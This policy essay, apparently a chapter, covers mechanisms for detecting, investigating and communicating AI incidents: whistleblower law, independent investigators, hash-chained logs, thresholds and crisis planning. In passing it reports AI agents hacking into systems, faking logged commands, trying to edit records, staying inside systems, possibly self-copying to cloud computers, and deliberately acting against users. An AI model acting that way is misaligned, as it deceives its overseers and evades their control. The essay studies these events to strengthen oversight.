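Confidentiality can make people more willing to report. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA programme, and in return the aviation regulator generally does not penalize unintentional violations. The programme now receives about 100,000 reports a year. But a confidential report does not create common knowledge, so an AI law would need a second rule on which incidents to make public and when.

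Nobody yet knows how well the Californian law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's general approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and officials check them, but they think California must still make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

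### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal what a company has decided not to report. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed more of the frauds than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission.

SB 53 forbids AI companies from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the protection to people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A contractor may not qualify, and neither may an engineer who finds a falsified safety test while repairing a server. The law protects reports to officials and managers, but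 not to journalists.

Protection from punishment has another limit. In the case of the two employees whose warnings OpenAI's executives overruled, it would have helped only if the employees had been willing to take a general worry to the authorities months before anything had happened.

### Investigators who do not need an invitation

OpenAI decided who could examine its records of the break-in, for how long and on which questions. It planned a two-day visit by Wijk and colleagues, then invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They took no payment from OpenAI. Nearly all their evidence came from 7 to 13 July, although the trouble had begun in May and agents were still inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

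The investigators also could not run the model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could read what the model had written, but could not test whether it would have stopped in a different situation. Anthropic did run this kind of test on Mythos 5.

A few weeks earlier, METR had listed what a full investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outsiders should be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to find what caused the behaviour. This could take months, so METR suggested that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts first.

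Air-accident investigators have legal powers that METR lacks. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders, and it can compel people to hand over documents. The manufacturer and the airline supply experts, but the board alone decides the probable cause. Nobody can use its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. Under international rules, investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days.

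No AI investigator has comparable powers. SB 53 does not require yearly outside audits, though SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have. Companies have offered some access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the companies they assess. Three weeks later, METR published the assessment from which Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. Evaluators need a right to publish their findings as well as a right of access, perhaps with a judge or a cleared official to settle disputes over trade secrets.

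Even an excellent investigation can fail to prevent the next disaster. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Within a month, Indonesian investigators published flight data showing that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down. American regulators told pilots how to respond if it happened again and let the aircraft keep flying. Countries grounded the 737 MAX only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157.

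### Logs and signed recordings

Investigators of an AI incident also need a reliable record of what happened, like the one a flight recorder provides after a plane crash. One method uses a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. If the company sends the latest hash to an outside body every hour, neither the company nor an AI agent can later rewrite the log without detection.

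Hashes cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was written, so a hash-chained log would have preserved the commands that OpenAI's agents faked. The agents also tried to edit older records, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the edits changed the originals. Developers should therefore record what agents do from a separate system that the agents cannot reach. Developers would also have to keep the records long enough to be useful, which is expensive and means storing customers' private conversations.

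A similar method can show where a photograph or video came from. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera calculates a hash of the picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the picture came from a camera with that key and that nobody has altered it since. In the earlier example, easily made fakes reduced a reasonable person's confidence in a video of a chemical accident from 91% to 25%. A signature that forgers could seldom obtain would restore most of the lost confidence.

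A signature would help only if it reached the viewer. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was artificial. Signing can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon cancelled the certificates for its signing service after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture that was not authentic. Even a valid signature proves only where a file came from, so a signed, real video of stopped pumps could not show who stopped them.

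Signing could also hurt honest witnesses. If people come to distrust unsigned video, they may ignore footage from a bystander whose phone is too old to sign it. And a signature could help a government trace someone who filmed its police. For AI incidents, it may be more useful for developers to sign their logs automatically. A reporter could then verify that a leaked log is authentic without the company's help, though that gives companies a reason not to sign.

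### Thresholds set in advance

A company and its critics have less room to argue about how serious an incident was if they agreed beforehand on what would count as serious. An *if-then commitment* states that if something specific happens, a developer or a government will take a specific step. For example, if an AI agent interrupts a public service without authorization, its developer might have to withdraw it from all such services within 24 hours and keep it out until outsiders have found the cause. People could support this rule without agreeing on whether AI might cause human extinction.

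Thresholds that depend on a measurement are harder to apply, as the estimates of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research showed. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which had calculated 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards once the speed-up passes 2. A company's best estimate is 1.97, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 0.3. The company can truthfully say that its best estimate is below the threshold, yet there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above it. A better rule would require safeguards once the chance of having passed 2 reaches 10%. The company would then have to act when its best estimate reached about 1.62, or about 1.36 if the standard deviation were 0.5. This gives the company a reason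 to measure more accurately, because greater uncertainty would trigger the safeguards at a lower estimate. But someone other than the company has to estimate the uncertainty, or the company could claim to be more certain than it is.

Thresholds have sometimes led companies to act. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work until security was stronger. But a company can also change a commitment that has become burdensome. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the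 new version, any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures that others can verify. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

Kaplan's reason was serious, and the same reason kept the two company heads in the earlier example from pausing. But the company could rewrite its promise just as it was becoming hard to keep, which is when an agreed threshold is supposed to be useful. Because the company had published the commitment, everyone could at least see that it had changed.

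Several companies could instead accept the same threshold and have a government enforce it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' published thresholds now differ substantially, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one. Uncertainty about a threshold can also prevent cooperation. In experiments published in 2014, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Groups often avoided the loss when they knew fairly precisely how much they needed to contribute, but almost always failed when the amount was very uncertain.

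A law would be harder for a company to rewrite, but it can go out of date. SB 53's definition of an incident was less than a year old when it failed to cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Lawmakers could require a review after every major incident, though companies would lobby at each one.

### Trusted messengers and conditional promises

People who distrust AI companies and safety institutes might believe a warning from someone on their own side. In October 2021, Bradley Larsen and colleagues spent about $100,000 on YouTube advertisements in which Donald Trump recommended COVID-19 vaccines. They showed the advertisements in a random selection of counties with low vaccination rates, and estimated that this led to about 104,000 extra vaccinations. That would be very cheap, but the evidence was weak, and the increase could have been due to chance.

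After an AI incident, a retired general, a union leader and a pastor might each examine the evidence and then present it together. Their audiences would see people they trusted agreeing with people they did not, which would bring the warning closer to common knowledge than three separate statements would. The messengers would need real access to the evidence, or they would only be endorsing a company's account. They might also lose their followers. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's 2010 primary after saying that climate change was real and proposing a carbon tax, though he had also departed from the party's line on several other issues.

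Another proposal is to tell people what others believe. This had almost no effect on support for climate action in the study of 11 countries, but it has worked elsewhere. In 2020 Leonardo Bursztyn and other economists reported that most young married men in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Telling them the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%. Each of these men could act without the others, whereas an AI company that pauses while its competitors continue may lose its customers.

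Companies and governments could make their promises conditional on one another. The Montreal Protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, together responsible for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it restricted, had ratified it, so the treaty did not require any country to give them up alone. AI companies could each sign a similar promise to pause after a specified incident, which would take effect only when all the named rivals had signed. An outside body could keep the promises private until then, so that no company would look weak by signing first. The arrangement would still need inspectors to catch cheats, and possibly a government's permission, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

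### Plans made before the event

A government that recognizes a warning may still have no response ready. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should spend less effort predicting which AI crisis will come and more identifying the abilities they would need in many different crises.

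A capability here means an action and something to apply it to, such as cutting off rented computing power. If an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, someone has to detect it, an agency has to take charge, and that agency needs the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. Planners can check today whether each of the three is in place, without knowing how likely the scenario is.

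Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They did this to avoid the bias of an older American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. They then judged whether each capability would be useful in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how effective it would be and how much harm it might do to others.

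The team had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, and nobody rated any of them more than twice. They judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. The gap between what governments would need and what they could improvise was widest for loss of control (62%) and narrowest for cyberattacks (36%). In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable. If a government had a 95% chance of managing each of the 12, and failures were independent, it would have only a 54% chance of managing all of them.

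These ratings are the team's own guesses, which it calls illustrative. Its most practical advice, which depends little on the numbers, is that governments should decide now which agency would lead in each kind of crisis and check that it has working contacts at AI companies and with allied regulators. These steps cost little and would help in most of the scenarios. The method does not cover when a government should act, so a plan would still need agreed thresholds. It would also need some protection against misuse, since a government may use a ready plan against the wrong target when people are frightened, as happened with the invasion of Iraq.

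### The Demos exercise

Mengesha and colleagues mostly asked what governments could do. In September 2025 Demos, a British think tank, and a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute brought together 30 experts from industry, universities and government to study what the public would believe. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) reports the results.

The experts developed four imaginary crises. In one, a hostile state spends months spreading plausible stories that British banks are weak. Thieves then take small sums from real accounts, people conclude that officials have been hiding the truth, and forged videos of trusted financial figures add to the panic. So many customers try to withdraw money that banking apps fail, which seems to confirm the stories. The other three are a far-right chemical attack that is blamed on a minority using deepfakes, a legal system that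 can no longer rely on its digital records, and a foreign technology power that uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

The experts mapped how people and organizations influenced one another in each crisis, then added possible remedies to the maps. Seger lists seven areas for action that came up in all four:

- local and regional news
- media and information literacy
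- records of where content and data came from
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
- management of risks from AI
- crisis protocols for online platforms
- government and regulatory preparedness

An exercise like this can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to issue a correction, or that every plan relies on the same mobile network. It cannot show how likely a crisis is, because adding detail to a story makes it feel more plausible but less probable. It also cannot show that a remedy works, only that experts expect it to. The participants were experts on related subjects, so it is not surprising that they found information problems in every crisis. Seger says that earlier exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events resembling the Southport riots. To judge that record, one would also need to know how many of the imagined crises never happened.

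Governments also have to act on what they learn. In 2016 a British exercise called Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic and showed that the country was not ready for one. Officials had not carried out many of its recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

The seven areas might help if an AI system escaped its developer's control, but none of the four Demos scenarios involved such an escape.

### Who decides what is true

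"Epistemic security" can sound like a reason for officials to decide what people may say. Demos' *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) called for new regulation and a clearer role for government, and Horton (2026) reports that the Turing centre has since urged Britain to prepare a crisis response to AI-enabled disinformation. A minister with such powers might use them to silence critics, or to suppress a warning about AI. The first report of a serious AI incident could be alarming, unconfirmed and contrary to what officials were saying, as Li Wenliang's message about a new illness was.

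Public suspicion can also defeat the policy. In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Critics compared it to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. The department suspended the board within a month and abolished it that August.

One reply is that most of the proposals here would not restrict anyone's speech. Reporting duties, investigators and preserved logs give the public more evidence, and they place demands on companies that hold records rather than on people who express opinions. This is convincing for those proposals, but not for crisis protocols that change what platforms show. GFMD, a network that supports independent media, proposes protocols that favour verified information while protecting free expression, but this leaves open who would verify the information, and in a crisis that would often be the government whose conduct is in question.

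Safeguards can reduce this danger. Platforms could add official information next to a disputed post instead of removing it. Emergency measures could expire after a few days unless a court renewed them, and platforms could publish every request from officials. The Folke Bernadotte Academy's *Responding to Hybrid Threats with Democratic Integrity*, a handbook from a Swedish government agency, warns that officials who sacrifice democratic values for security weaken the society they are defending. Restraint is also practical, because people who have seen officials suppress true reports have good reason to doubt the next official warning.

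### Too many alarms

If governments required companies to report every escape and deception, the public might stop paying attention. METR's May report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' wishes. Tornado warnings suggest that this danger is real. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

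Sending every report to specialists and telling the public about the few that pass a second check would be better than hiding incidents. Hiding them would avoid tiring the public, but it would also throw away evidence. Suppose companies report 100 incidents, 5 of which reveal a real danger. Suppose also that the specialists are as accurate as the better observer in the earlier table, who caught 84% of real dangers and raised an alarm over 16% of harmless incidents.

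| Procedure | Real dangers announced | False alarms announced | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 4.2 | 15.1 | 22% |
| Two independent checks | 3.5 | 2.4 | 60% |

The public would hear about 6 alarms instead of 19, and most of them would be real. But the second check would also dismiss some real dangers, so the number of real dangers announced would fall from 4.2 to 3.5. Specialists could make up for this by using a lower criterion at the first check, where a false alarm takes up only their time. They could also publish the incidents they dismissed, with their reasons, so that outsiders could find mistakes.

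The second check would need new evidence, such as the victim's own records. If both teams relied on the same company's summary, or used the same AI model to read the logs, they would tend to make the same mistakes. The second check would also take time, and some warnings might need a response before it could be done.
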